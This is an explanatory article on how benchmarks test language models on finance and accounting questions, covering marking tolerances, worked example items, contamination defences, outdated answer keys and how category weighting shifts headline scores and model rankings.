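# Testing language models on quantitative finance and accounting questions: what the benchmarks measure and where they mislead

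## What a finance benchmark asks and how it produces a score

A finance benchmark is a fixed set of questions about accounting, investment, derivatives and risk. Researchers put the questions to a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to measure the share it answers correctly. Most questions look like textbook exercises or professional exam questions. The model reads a short scenario, often with a table of figures, and has to give a number, choose an option or write a brief explanation.

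Each separately marked question is an item. The answer key holds the reference answers, and a marking rule settles when a model's answer agrees with the key. For numerical items the rule usually includes a tolerance, ε, because two sound calculations can differ in the last decimal place. An answer *a* earns the mark against a key *k* if

|*a* − *k*| / |*k*| ≤ ε

If the answer key says 25 and the tolerance is 1%, any answer from 24.75 to 25.25 counts as correct. In the simplest case, the headline score is the number of correct items divided by the number attempted. *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 205 risk questions. The model got 185 right, for a headline score of 90.2%.

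Models tend to answer in paragraphs, so a benchmark has to extract the number before comparing it with the answer key. In *FinanceMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) told each model to end with a set sentence containing a single figure, which software then extracted. The software sometimes failed to find the figure. Even when it found one, they estimated that format mismatches between the answer and the key could cause errors of around 2%. The headline score therefore depends a little on the marking software as well as on the model.

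### One solved question from each subject

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their benchmark, FinanceMath, with an accounting question about two companies. Company A held a passive 15% stake in Company B in 2018 and paid cash to raise it to 50% from 1 January 2019. The model has to find the change in Company A's total liabilities between the two years under proportionate consolidation, where an owner adds its percentage share of each line of the other company's accounts to the same line in its own. A table gives eight lines of accounts for both companies in both years.

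In 2018 the passive stake is just an investment, and none of B's debts enter A's accounts. A's liabilities are the 1,200 in the table. In 2019 they are A's own 900 plus half of B's 650, or 1,225. The change is

900 + 0.5 × 650 − 1,200 = 25

The arithmetic is easy, but a model can get the accounting wrong. Consolidating B in full gives 350. Adding 15% of B's debts in 2018 as well gives −65. The model whose answer Zhao and colleagues print gave 1,200, which is A's liabilities for 2018.

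A standard derivatives question concerns two options on the same share. A call gives its holder the right to buy the share at a fixed price, the strike, and a put gives the right to sell at that price. Suppose the share costs 100 and pays no dividend. Both options have a strike of 100 and can be exercised only on a single date one year from now. The call costs 8, and the interest rate is 5%, continuously compounded. What is the put worth?

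Somebody who owns the share and the put will have, in a year, either the share or 100, whichever is worth more. Somebody who owns the call and enough cash to grow to 100 will have exactly the same. Two holdings with the same outcome must cost the same today, a relation known as put-call parity:

put + share = call + strike × e^(−*rT*)

put = 8 + 100 × e^(−0.05) − 100 = 8 + 95.12 − 100 = 3.12

If interest is compounded once a year instead, the answer is 3.24, about 3.7% higher. *FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) would count this as correct because it allows a tolerance of 5%, but *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) would not, because it allows only 0.2%.

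In portfolio management a typical item asks for the risk of a mixture. Put 60% of the money in a share fund whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20%, and 40% in a bond fund with a standard deviation of 10%, and let the correlation between them be 0.3. The variance of the whole is

0.6² × 0.20² + 0.4² × 0.10² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.01888

and its square root, the standard deviation, is 13.7%. The tempting wrong answer is the weighted average, 16%, which ignores the fact that the two funds do not always fall together. Here the question fixes the weights. Choosing them is a harder problem and a rarer one in benchmarks: according to *Constructing a Portfolio Optimization Benchmark Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), most finance sets concentrate on language tasks and few test portfolio construction or the trade-off between risk and return.

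The best-known risk calculation is value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated fraction of days. Take a portfolio of $10 million whose daily returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.2%. One day in a hundred, a normal variable falls more than 2.326 standard deviations below its mean, so the one-day 99% value-at-risk is

2.326 × 0.012 × $10,000,000 ≈ $279,000

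Newer risk questions add a rule that changes the inputs. In an example from Yousefi and colleagues, a bank has $50 million of eligible liquid assets and $45 million of stressed cash outflows, so its liquidity coverage ratio is 111.11%. A downgrade then makes $8 million of the assets ineligible, which lowers the ratio to 93.33%. A model can divide correctly and still answer 111.11% if it doesn't exclude the ineligible assets.

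All four questions include every fact the model needs. Tang and colleagues designed their set this way so that a wrong answer would point to faulty reasoning rather than missing information. An accountant working from a client's files seldom has all the necessary facts laid out like this.

### Answering in words and answering by program

A model usually works through such a question in one of two ways. It can write out each step in words and do the arithmetic as it goes, which researchers call chain-of-thought, or it can write a short program that a computer runs to get the answer. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed the second method.

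An item from Tang and colleagues shows the difference. A hedge fund starts with $120 million and earns 35% in a year. It charges a management fee of 2% of year-end assets, plus an incentive fee of 20% on whatever remains above a 5% hurdle after the management fee. What do investors earn, in millions? In words, the model has to produce every intermediate figure itself: 162, then 3.24, then 158.76, and so on. By program, it only has to set the calculation up:

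```python
end = 120 * 1.35
fee = end * 0.02
bonus = max(0, end - fee - 120 * 1.05) * 0.20
print(round(end - fee - bonus - 120, 2))   # 32.21
```

In 2022, the case for having language models write programs instead of calculating in words was that the models were bad at arithmetic, especially with large numbers and repeated steps. Chen, Ma and colleagues worked out that a model with a 90% chance of getting each addition right has less than a 1% chance of getting fifty in a row right. They tried both methods on FinQA (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a set of questions about company reports. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 58.2% working in words and 74.0% writing programs, even though the marking was more lenient for answers in words.

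Three years later, models not trained to reason at length were still more accurate when they wrote programs than when they worked in words. On the 238 hardest questions in FinanceReasoning, Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, answered 65.6% correctly in words and 83.6% with programs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 83.2% in words and 85.3% with programs. Long reasoning gave most of the benefit of writing a program, but R1 used 742,000 tokens (word fragments) to answer the questions in words, while GPT-4o used 54,000 to answer them with programs.

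By late 2026 the original argument was much weaker for the best models. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested twelve models on questions from Japanese finance exams, with no calculator or other tool. Calculation errors were rare, and most mistakes came from missing knowledge. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored 100% on an advanced bookkeeping exam without tools.

Writing a program doesn't correct a wrong method. If a model consolidates all of Company B instead of half, the program calculates 350 correctly from the wrong inputs, and the answer is still wrong. Some models also struggle to write programs that run. In the 2024 FinanceMath results, Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, scored 31.4% when it reasoned in words but 10.8% when it wrote programs, largely because so many of them failed to execute.

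### From company reports to exams and agents

The first benchmarks tested whether a model could find figures in a company report and combine them. *FinQA* (Chen and colleagues) contains 8,281 questions on the earnings reports of large American companies. About 59% of them need only one step of arithmetic, and the most common operation is division, because analysts use ratios so often. The best system of 2021 got 65% right. *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) contains 16,552 similar questions. To answer one about the percentage change in a company's gaming revenue, a model must find 11,386 and 10,353 in a table and compute (11,386 − 10,353) / 10,353 = 9.98%. The best system in the paper reached 58.0 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit to answers that partly match the key.

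Someone with no training in finance could answer the gaming question. FinanceMath, a set of 1,200 questions, was meant to also require financial knowledge, such as what proportionate consolidation means. It still tests report reading in the 40% of questions that include a table. Zhao and colleagues tested 51 models, in the versions available in mid-2024, on 1,000 of the questions. The table shows some of their results.

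| Model (2024) | In words | By program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 54.7% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 54.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.9% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.0% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.6% | 34.3% |

People usually quote GPT-4o's 60.9% from this work, the best score for solving the problems in words, though the same model scored six points higher when it wrote programs. By subject, its scores in words were 69.4% on both accounting and portfolio management, 55.4% on derivatives and 45.8% on quantitative analysis. Writing programs raised its quantitative analysis score to 75.0% but lowered its accounting score to 60.3%. The drop in accounting fits the consolidation example, because the hard part of an accounting question is often deciding which figures to add.

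The next group of questions came from professional exams. *Construction of a Japanese Financial Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Hirano, 2024) drew on exams and practice papers for Japanese accountants, financial planners, securities analysts and brokers. Sugiura and colleagues followed with 321 items from six exams held in 2026, including essays and answer forms as well as multiple choice. Last came agent tests, in which the model must search for its own material and use tools. Sugiura and colleagues cite the Finance Agent Benchmark of 2025, where models research recent company filings through web search.

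Scores on the newer question sets are far above those of 2024. Six of the eleven configurations that Yousefi and colleagues tested scored between 80.0% and 90.2%. On the Japanese exams, Claude Fable 5 reached 95.8% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 93.6%.

### Why these scores do not make a trend line

The difference between 60.9% in 2024 and 95.8% in 2026 shows very little about how much models improved, because the two scores come from sets with different questions and different standards for a correct answer.

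| Set | Source | Best result | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceMath | Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, 67.0% by program | Final number matches the key |
| FinanceReasoning, hard questions | Tang and colleagues | OpenAI o1, 89.1% by program | Within 0.2%, with the right unit and sign |
| FinChain | Xie and colleagues | GPT-4.1, 84.7% of final answers | Within 5% |
| RiskReason | Yousefi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 90.2% | Every requested part is right |
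| JFinBench | Sugiura and colleagues | Claude Fable 5, 95.8% | One rule per question type, with part marks for forms and essays |

The same model can score about 18 points higher on one benchmark than on another. GPT-4o, answering in words, scored 60.9% on FinanceMath and averaged 79.0% over the three difficulty levels of FinanceReasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. It answered 83.2% of Tang and colleagues' hard questions correctly in words, but got only 29.0% of final answers right on FinChain, even though FinChain's tolerance is 25 times as wide and a typical solution takes two to four steps. DeepSeek-V3.1, from the same company, scored 84.3% on FinChain. I think R1's low score more likely reflects how it presented its answers, or how the software read them, than ignorance of finance.

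The same model can get different scores even on a single question set. Tang and colleagues reviewed 200 FinanceMath questions, corrected 15 answers, reworded 45 unclear questions, and tightened the marking. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 71.0% to 83.5%, while the score of an older model, DeepSeek-V3, rose only from 58.5% to 59.5%. The gap between them nearly doubled.

The limit on answer length also changed over the period. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues capped each answer at 512 tokens, a few paragraphs at most, while Sugiura and colleagues allowed 131,072. A model that reasons at length could not have shown its full ability within 512 tokens.

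Progress is easier to see when the questions, answer key and marking stay the same. On the 2026 Japanese exams, scores for models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI rose from 59.1% for Kimi K2.6 to 79.9% for K3 and 83.4% for K3.1 Pro.

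## Where the questions come from and what that makes them test

Most finance benchmarks reuse material written to teach or examine people. Textbooks, encyclopaedia articles and professional exams save researchers work because specialists have already worked out the answers. Some researchers instead invent their own scenarios or write templates that software fills with new numbers. The source affects what a score means, because a model can get a textbook exercise right either because it understands the subject or because the exercise and its solution were in its training data.

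### Textbook exercises

*XFINBENCH* (Zhang, Cao and Liao, 2025) draws on 2,018 end-of-chapter questions from three graduate textbooks on corporate finance, derivatives, and money and banking. The books and their solution manuals came from public websites. Many of the questions are better suited to a classroom than to automatic grading. One asks students to discuss the advantages and disadvantages of options and forward contracts. Another asks what an investment is worth if its payments last 15 years, then 40 years, then forever.

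GPT-4o rewrote these as items with a single checkable answer. It turned discussion questions into true-or-false statements or multiple-choice questions with one right option and two plausible wrong ones, and it split long calculations into separate items. This produced 6,227 items. A second pass removed those that lacked necessary background or whose answer disagreed with the manual, which left 4,235. (Zhang and colleagues give the discarded share as 35.2%, but a fall from 6,227 to 4,235 is 32.0%.) Three people who could see the manual's answer then rated each item, and 98.0% of items averaged at least 4 out of 5 for correctness.

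Rewriting discussion questions as true-or-false statements makes some of them easier. A student asked to discuss options and forwards has to recall the differences and decide which ones matter, while a model only has to recognise that a statement such as "the holder of an option can let it lapse, but the holder of a forward must go through with the trade" is true. True-or-false items make up 42% of XFinBench.

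Splitting a calculation into separate questions also changes its purpose. Suppose the investment pays $1,000 a year and the interest rate is 8%. It is worth $8,559 if the payments last 15 years, $11,925 if they last 40 and $12,500 if they never stop. In the textbook, the sequence teaches that payments in the distant future add very little. As separate questions, the three test nearly the same calculation, and a model that can apply the formula gets three marks for it.

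GPT-4o also took the finished test. It scored 63.6%, while OpenAI's o1 scored 67.3%, so any advantage GPT-4o had from answering questions it had worded itself was not enough to put it first.

### Problems built from formulas

Tang and colleagues built their questions from formulas. They collected 6,138 articles from Investopedia, an online encyclopaedia of finance, and had GPT-4o turn the calculations in them into short Python functions. Finance experts corrected the results, which gave a library of 3,133 functions. Tang and colleagues chose 1,250 of these, favouring complex calculations and obscure topics, and GPT-4o wrote a problem and solution for each. Eight graduate students checked the output, two to a problem, and two holders of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification settled disagreements. This process produced 908 new problems.

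The other 1,330 problems in FinanceReasoning are revised versions of questions from four older sets. (FinanceReasoning gives this number as 1,420 in its text, but the four sets add up to 1,330, and only that number gives the stated total of 2,238.) Of the 1,330, 1,083 come from FinQA and TAT-QA, two sets of questions about company reports from 2021, so almost half of FinanceReasoning still tests report reading.

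A problem built from a formula tends to contain the formula's inputs and little else. The library's function for an investor's net return from a hedge fund takes five inputs: the initial investment, the growth rate, the management fee, the incentive fee and the hurdle. The earlier hedge-fund question supplies exactly those five numbers. The model has to combine them in the right order, but it doesn't have to ignore irrelevant numbers or find missing ones.

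### A difficulty score that counts operations

To sort their problems into easy, medium and hard, Tang and colleagues calculated a score from each solution program:

rc = ln(max(*o*, 1)) + ln(max(*l* + *p*, 1))

Here *o* is the number of operators, such as plus and times, *l* is the number of lines of code and *p* is the number of pairs of parentheses. Because of the logarithms, doubling the number of operators adds 0.69, whether from two to four or from ten to twenty. The "max" prevents a logarithm of zero when a program has no operators.

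The hedge-fund question shows how the count works:

```python
end = 120 * 1.35                               # 1 operator
fee = end * 0.02                               # 1 operator
bonus = max(0, end - fee - 120 * 1.05) * 0.20  # 4 operators, 1 pair of parentheses
print(round(end - fee - bonus - 120, 2))       # 3 operators, 2 pairs of parentheses
```

Nine operators, four lines and three pairs of parentheses give a score of ln 9 + ln(4 + 3) ≈ 4.14. This falls between the averages for medium and hard problems in the table, which also gives GPT-4o's accuracy at each level.

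| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,000 | 1,000 | 238 |
| Operators (average) | 1.77 | 3.79 | 10.12 |
| Lines of code (average) | 3.13 | 4.27 | 9.49 |
| Pairs of parentheses (average) | 0.80 | 3.28 | 11.21 |
| Difficulty score (average) | 1.69 | 3.00 | 4.88 |
| GPT-4o in words | 86.8% | 84.6% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o by program | 88.1% | 87.9% | 83.6% |

The score depends partly on programming style. The library's own function for the same hedge-fund calculation has seven lines, 11 operators and six pairs of parentheses, not counting the line that names the function. It scores ln 11 + ln 13 = 4.96, which is above the hard average.

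A bigger weakness is that the formula ignores the judgement needed to choose a method. The program for the consolidation question about Companies A and B is one line, 900 + 0.5 × 650 − 1,200. With three operators and no parentheses, it scores ln 3 + ln 1 = 1.10, well below the average for easy questions. The hard part is deciding which liabilities to include, which happens before anyone writes the program.

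GPT-4o's results suggest that the score mostly reflects the amount of arithmetic. The model's accuracy fell by 21 points from easy to hard problems when it worked in words, but by only 4.5 points when it wrote programs and a computer did the arithmetic.

Tang and colleagues have some evidence that problems with high difficulty scores also require harder choices. They examined 80 problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong when writing programs. A wrong formula explained 1 of the 20 failures on easy problems and 14 of the 40 on hard ones. These samples are small, though, and the difficulty score hardly separates easy problems from medium ones. When it reasoned in words instead of code, R1 did slightly better on medium problems (91.1%) than on easy ones (89.8%).

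### Exams written for people

Professional exams test more than calculation. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 980 practice questions for the three levels of the CFA, a qualification for investment professionals. The 540 Level I and 176 Level II questions come from the CFA Institute's official practice material. The 264 Level III questions come from AnalystPrep, a commercial publisher, and may be less subtle than those on the real exam.

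Level I of the CFA exam has short, independent questions. At Level II, the candidate reads a case and answers four questions about it. Half of the Level III questions need a written answer. Of the Level I questions, 22% involve a calculation, compared with 42% in a mock set from an earlier study. This is partly because the CFA Institute moved basic calculations into preparatory reading in 2024 to put more weight on applying concepts.

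One of the Level II cases includes an ethics question that no encyclopaedia formula would lead to. An analyst and his supervisor build a portfolio model for their own use. After their firm's research director looks at it and decides the firm doesn't need it, they sell it to a pension manager and tell their employer about the sale. According to the answer key, neither of them broke the profession's ethical rules. GPT-5 answered that both did, because they had not obtained written consent first.

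Sugiura and colleagues drew the 321 items of JFinBench from six Japanese exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking, all from May to August 2026. The organisers publish the exams as PDFs with layouts that ordinary text-extraction software can't handle, so Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed each page. Claude Code, a coding agent, then wrote software to split the transcripts into items. A native Japanese speaker compared every item with the original page, which took about two hours per exam. This check caught errors such as cropped diagrams and conditions inside a question that the software had mistaken for answer options.

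JFinBench can only include exams whose papers are public, so it leaves out the Japanese exam for securities analysts. As a result, the set leans towards accounting, tax and law rather than investment. Many of its questions test knowledge of statutes. In one, the model has to pick the two correct statements out of four about company accounts, which it can't do by arithmetic.

### Invented scenarios and changeable numbers

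Researchers who invent their own questions can decide exactly what each one tests. Yousefi and colleagues wrote the tasks in RiskReason by hand, with made-up banks, contracts and market shocks. The 175 standard tasks each cover one risk calculation or a modest combination. The 30 long tasks each link several calculations, so the result of one step affects the next.

In one long task, a bank has $100 million of assets, $10 million of equity and $3 million of cash. It has borrowed $38 million against bonds worth $50 million. Interest rates rise by one percentage point, and the bonds lose 4% of their value, or $2 million. The lender also starts counting only 75% of the bonds' value as security. The bank now needs $38 million / 0.75 = $50.67 million of bonds to secure the loan but has $48 million, so it must pay the $2.67 million difference in cash.

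That leaves $0.33 million, below the $1 million of cash that the bank must hold, so it borrows another $0.67 million. The loss and the new loan bring its assets to $98.67 million and its equity to $8 million. Assets are now 12.33 times equity, and the limit is 12. Finally, the model has to work out how much new equity, *x*, would bring the bank back to the limit:

(98.67 + *x*) / (8 + *x*) = 12, so *x* ≈ 0.242

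The answer is about $242,000. GPT-6 Astra got all 11 of the requested figures right.

The task specifies that the bond loss reduces both assets and equity, and that a new loan adds cash and debt but does not change equity. A model can therefore succeed by carefully following a long chain of instructions, without knowing how a bank would record these events. Some other RiskReason tasks leave out a necessary fact on purpose, and the correct response is to name the missing fact or give the range the answer must fall in. These tasks are closer to office work than questions that always have one number as the answer.

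Xie and colleagues took another approach in FinChain. They chose 58 topics and, with help from a language model and financial experts, wrote five templates for each, or 290 in total. A template is a question with blanks for the numbers, together with a program that fills the blanks and calculates every step of the solution. One of them covers compound interest. A simplified version of the calculation would look like this:

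```python
principal = random.randint(10, 100) * 100
rate = random.randint(2, 12) / 100
years = random.randint(2, 10)
value = principal * (1 + rate) ** years
interest = value - principal
```

If the program picks $5,000, 4% and three years, the interest is $624.32. If it picks $8,200, 6% and seven years, the interest is $4,129.77. Xie and colleagues can produce as many questions as they like this way, each with the correct value for every intermediate step, but all questions from the same template need the same method. The solutions are short, averaging two steps for basic templates and just under four for advanced ones.

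### Contamination and the defences against it

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Companies train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where textbook exercises and past exam papers are easy to find. A model may answer contaminated questions from memory, so its score can overstate how well it would do on new problems.

How much this matters is hard to measure. *FAMMA* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,945 questions from public textbooks and exams, and later added 103 new ones written by four finance practitioners, whose answers were kept private. In results from 2025, every model scored 25 to 40 points lower on the new questions. OpenAI's o1 fell from 88% to 60%, although a more detailed breakdown in the same work gives its score on the new questions as 51.4%.

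This drop is weak evidence of leaked answers, because differences between the two sets could also explain it. About 54% of the public questions were multiple choice, compared with 15% of the new ones. The practitioners also expanded only seven core problems into the new questions and translated them into three languages, so the 103 items amount to about 35 different questions. When o1 could write and run programs, it scored 78.6% on the new questions, which means it could set up most of them correctly and had been getting the arithmetic wrong. Multiple-choice options help a model catch arithmetic errors, because a wrong result won't match any of them.

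The most common defence is to keep the answers secret, as Zhang and colleagues do for the 3,235 items in XFinBench's test portion. But they downloaded the textbooks and solution manuals from public websites, and companies that train models could have done the same. Secrecy hides the exact statements that GPT-4o wrote, but a model may already have seen the worked solutions behind them. Secrecy protects newly written questions much better, such as the 103 from Xue and colleagues.

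Keeping answers secret also prevents outsiders from checking them. When Tang and colleagues revised older question sets, they could correct the 200 FinanceMath questions with public answers but not the 1,000 without.

Researchers can also search the web for each question and remove any that turn up. This catches exact copies but misses paraphrases, pages that have since disappeared, and material behind a paywall. Patel and colleagues used recent practice exams that people have to pay for, but they still couldn't rule out that reworded versions or discussions of the questions had reached the models' training data.

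Changing the numbers in a question exposes a model that has memorised only the final answer. If the hedge fund earns 30% instead of 35%, the investors' return is $27.50 million, and a model that answers $32.21 million is repeating the original answer. But a model that has memorised the solution will still pass, because it can repeat the same steps with the new figure. A better test changes the numbers enough to alter the steps. If the fund earns 6%, its value after the management fee is $124.66 million, which is below the hurdle of $126 million, so no incentive fee is due and investors earn $4.66 million. A model that copies the old solution without checking the hurdle gets this wrong.

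Templates make it easy to change the numbers in a question. Xie and colleagues describe their data as "contamination-free", which is true of the numbers in a newly generated question, but the templates are public. A company could generate thousands of examples from them and train a model on the results. The model would then have practised all 290 methods, and testing it with new numbers would not reveal this. Invented scenarios have a similar problem. Yousefi and colleagues avoided copying published exercises, but they have put their own tasks online, where future models may train on them.

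The strongest defence is to use questions that didn't exist when the company trained the model. JFinBench tests twelve models on six exams, all held after the training data ends for the three models whose companies report a cutoff date. Several of the other nine models came out in September or October 2026, after all six exams.

A model's release date is more useful, since a model can't have trained on an exam that took place after its release. The tax accountant exam was on 4–6 August 2026. Claude Fable 5 had the best score of the twelve, 79.4%, and it came out in June, so it can't have trained on the exam paper.

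Two Moonshot AI models allow a further check for leaked questions. Kimi K3 came out in July, and K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of it, came out in October. If K3.1 Pro had learned from the August tax exam, it should have scored higher than K3 there, but it scored 48.1% and K3 scored 48.3%. On the May accountancy exam, which predates both models, K3.1 Pro scored five points higher than K3. These results show no sign of a leak, though they don't rule one out because the tax exam has only 40 items.

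Answers to new exams soon appear online, where models can come across them. Sugiura and colleagues also tested the models with web access and told them not to look up answer keys. In 8 of 11,556 attempts with one agent program, the answer appeared in the preview text of a search result and the model's final answer matched it, although the agent had not been searching for answers. They scored these attempts as zero. They plan to replace the questions with ones from later exams, which is realistic because converting all six exams took only about 12 hours of human checking.

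### Answers that go out of date

The answer key to an old question can also become wrong. Suppose a question asks for the tax on a profit of $1 million without giving the rate, and the key says $350,000. If the government later cuts the rate from 35% to 21%, the correct answer becomes $210,000. A model that uses the current rate then loses the mark, and one that uses the old rate gets it. This problem mainly affects questions on tax, accounting standards and financial regulation. It doesn't affect questions on put-call parity, or RiskReason's questions about invented banks, because those include the banks' rules.

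Earlier Japanese benchmarks used exams from 2013 to 2023, along with undated sample questions. For an undated question, nobody can be sure which version of the law the answer key follows. Sugiura and colleagues therefore state the date in every prompt. In the accountancy questions, for example, they tell the model to apply the laws in force on 1 April 2026, so the answer key stays correct for that date even if the law changes later.

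Stating a question's date doesn't tell the model what the law was on that date. In March 2026, Japan merged two sets of rules on consolidated accounts and renumbered the articles. Claude Fable 5, whose training data ends in January 2026, was given a question with four statements about company accounts. Without tools, it failed all three attempts because it applied the old rules to two of the statements. With web access, it looked up the amended rules and answered correctly all three times.

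The newest exams are the least likely to have leaked into a model's training data, but they are also the most likely to depend on rules that changed after that data ends. A wrong answer may then mean only that the model's information is a few months old, which matters much less if it can search the web when people use it.

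## How the number of questions in each category shapes the result

Benchmarks rarely have the same number of questions on every subject. JFinBench has 93 items from an accountancy exam but 24 from an advanced bookkeeping exam, because the 2026 exams differ in length. RiskReason has 36 tasks on credit risk and one on model risk. These counts affect how much each subject contributes to the headline score and how precisely the benchmark measures a model's ability in that subject.

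### Two ways to average the same answers

Suppose a benchmark has *k* categories, and a model scores *s*ᵢ on category *i*, which contains *n*ᵢ items. The question-weighted average counts every item equally:

(*n*₁*s*₁ + *n*₂*s*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*s*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)

The category-weighted average counts every category equally, whatever its size:

(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) / *k*

Sugiura and colleagues use the category-weighted average for JFinBench, with each of the six exams as a category. Claude Fable 5's headline score is therefore

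(97.1 + 79.4 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 98.0) / 6 = 95.8

Weighted by question, the same results give

(93 × 97.1 + 40 × 79.4 + 65 × 100 + 66 × 100 + 24 × 100 + 33 × 98.0) / 321 = 96.4

The table shows the scores by exam for six of the twelve models, with both averages. Nissho is Japan's standard bookkeeping certificate, and Zensho is a bookkeeping test taken mainly by students at commercial high schools.

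| Exam | Items | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Qwen3.8 Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy | 93 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Tax | 40 | 79.4 | 73.7 | 60.7 | 48.1 | 28.8 | 23.1 |
| Financial planning | 65 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 | 87.7 | 39.5 | 50.3 |
| Bank counter services | 66 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 90.9 | 73.7 | 76.3 |
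| Nissho bookkeeping | 24 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 87.4 | 76.4 |
| Zensho bookkeeping | 33 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 85.9 | 92.9 | 79.8 | 82.8 |
| **Category-weighted** | | 95.8 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 83.4 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
| **Question-weighted** | | 96.4 | 94.8 | 90.4 | 83.6 | 60.6 | 61.3 |

The choice of average changes the order of the last two models. The two bookkeeping exams contain 18% of the questions but make up a third of the category-weighted score, and Qwen3.8 Flash does well on the Nissho exam. Weighting by question reduces the exams' influence and puts MiMo-V2.6-Pro ahead. The published order was already uncertain, since the two models were 0.4 points apart and each model's score varied by about a point between runs.

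Category weighting prevents a long exam from dominating the result, but it can give a few questions too much influence. In JFinBench, one Nissho question counts almost four times as much as one accountancy question. Yousefi and colleagues sort the 205 tasks in RiskReason into 15 financial domains, but they report a question-weighted score. If they weighted the domains equally, the imbalance would be far worse than in JFinBench, because the single task on model risk would be worth 6.7 points of the overall score.

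When every question counts equally, the result leans towards the subjects with the most questions. RiskReason has 32 tasks on investments and portfolio management, with an average difficulty rating of 8.7, and 8 on enterprise risk, with an average of 20.3. The ratings are the researchers' own estimates, which they haven't checked against how often models or people fail. If the ratings are roughly right, the headline score depends much more on an easy subject than on a hard one.

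The share of questions in each topic hardly affects the overall score of a model that does about equally well in every topic. Derivatives made up 3.2% of the Level I questions in an early study of mock CFA exams and 8.0% in the newer set that Patel and colleagues used. GPT-4o scored 90.6% on the newer set, and the same answers would score 90.5% under the earlier study's topic weights.

### What either average leaves out

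Kimi K3.1 Pro's two averages on JFinBench, 83.4 and 83.6, are almost the same, but its scores on individual exams range from 48.1 in tax to 96.8 in Nissho bookkeeping. Claude Fable 5 has three perfect scores but loses a fifth of the marks in tax, where the questions require essays and long forms. Someone choosing a model for a tax practice would learn little from either average.

If a tax firm gave the tax exam half the total weight and each of the other exams a tenth, Fable 5 would score 89.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 69.3. Fable 5's lead would grow from 12 points to 20 without any change in the models' answers.

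Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, builds its Finance & Accounting Index in a similar way. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights reflect how often each capability appears in real tasks, using a list of work activities modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The weights have changed over time, and the German version of the page, *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes*, shows an older set. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the sizes of the current tests.

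| Capability | Older weight | Current weight | Current test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step office projects | 30% | 30% | AA-Briefcase, 91 tasks |
| Business knowledge | 30% | 25% | Business part of AA-Omniscience (3,000 questions in all) |
| Reasoning | 20% | 15% | HLE-Diamond, 1,000 questions |
| Avoiding made-up answers | 5% | 15% | Business part of AA-Omniscience |
| Working across business software | 10% | 10% | Finance part of AutomationBench-AA (657 tasks in all) |
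| Long documents | 5% | 5% | GDP.pdf, 100 tasks |

Such a revision can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 70 on business knowledge and 30 on avoiding made-up answers, because it guesses when it doesn't know, and model B scores 55 and 60. If they score the same on everything else, A leads by 3 points under the older weights, and B leads by 0.75 under the current ones.

Matching the number of questions in each category to how often that task comes up at work gives a reason for each number, but it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake could do. An accountant might read a long loan agreement only a few times a year, yet misreading one clause could do more damage than a dozen small spreadsheet errors.

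The tests also match finance work only loosely. AA-Briefcase has the largest weight, and its 91 tasks come from four simulated business projects. Of the five sample workflows in Artificial Analysis' *Finance & Accounting Index*, two are clearly financial: explaining changes in an acquisition target's earnings, and reconstructing a year of expense claims before an audit. The other three concern a delayed software rollout, conflicting consumer surveys and warehouse picking errors. Artificial Analysis advises that individual test results may be more informative than the combined score for a specific use.

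### How uncertain a score on twelve questions is

Category scores avoid the weighting problem, but each is based on fewer questions. The table below shows how many multiple-choice questions Patel and colleagues had on each CFA topic, and how many Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, got wrong when asked to reason step by step.

| Topic | Level I questions | Errors | Level II questions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
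| Ethics | 81 | 3 | 24 | 5 |
| Quantitative methods | 43 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Economics | 41 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Financial reporting | 66 | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Corporate issuers | 41 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Equity investments | 67 | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| Fixed income | 65 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Derivatives | 43 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Alternative investments | 36 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Portfolio management | 57 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **540** | **16** | **176** | **14** |

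Gemini 3.0 Pro made two mistakes on derivatives at each level, but its score was 95% at Level I and 83% at Level II because Level II had fewer derivatives questions.

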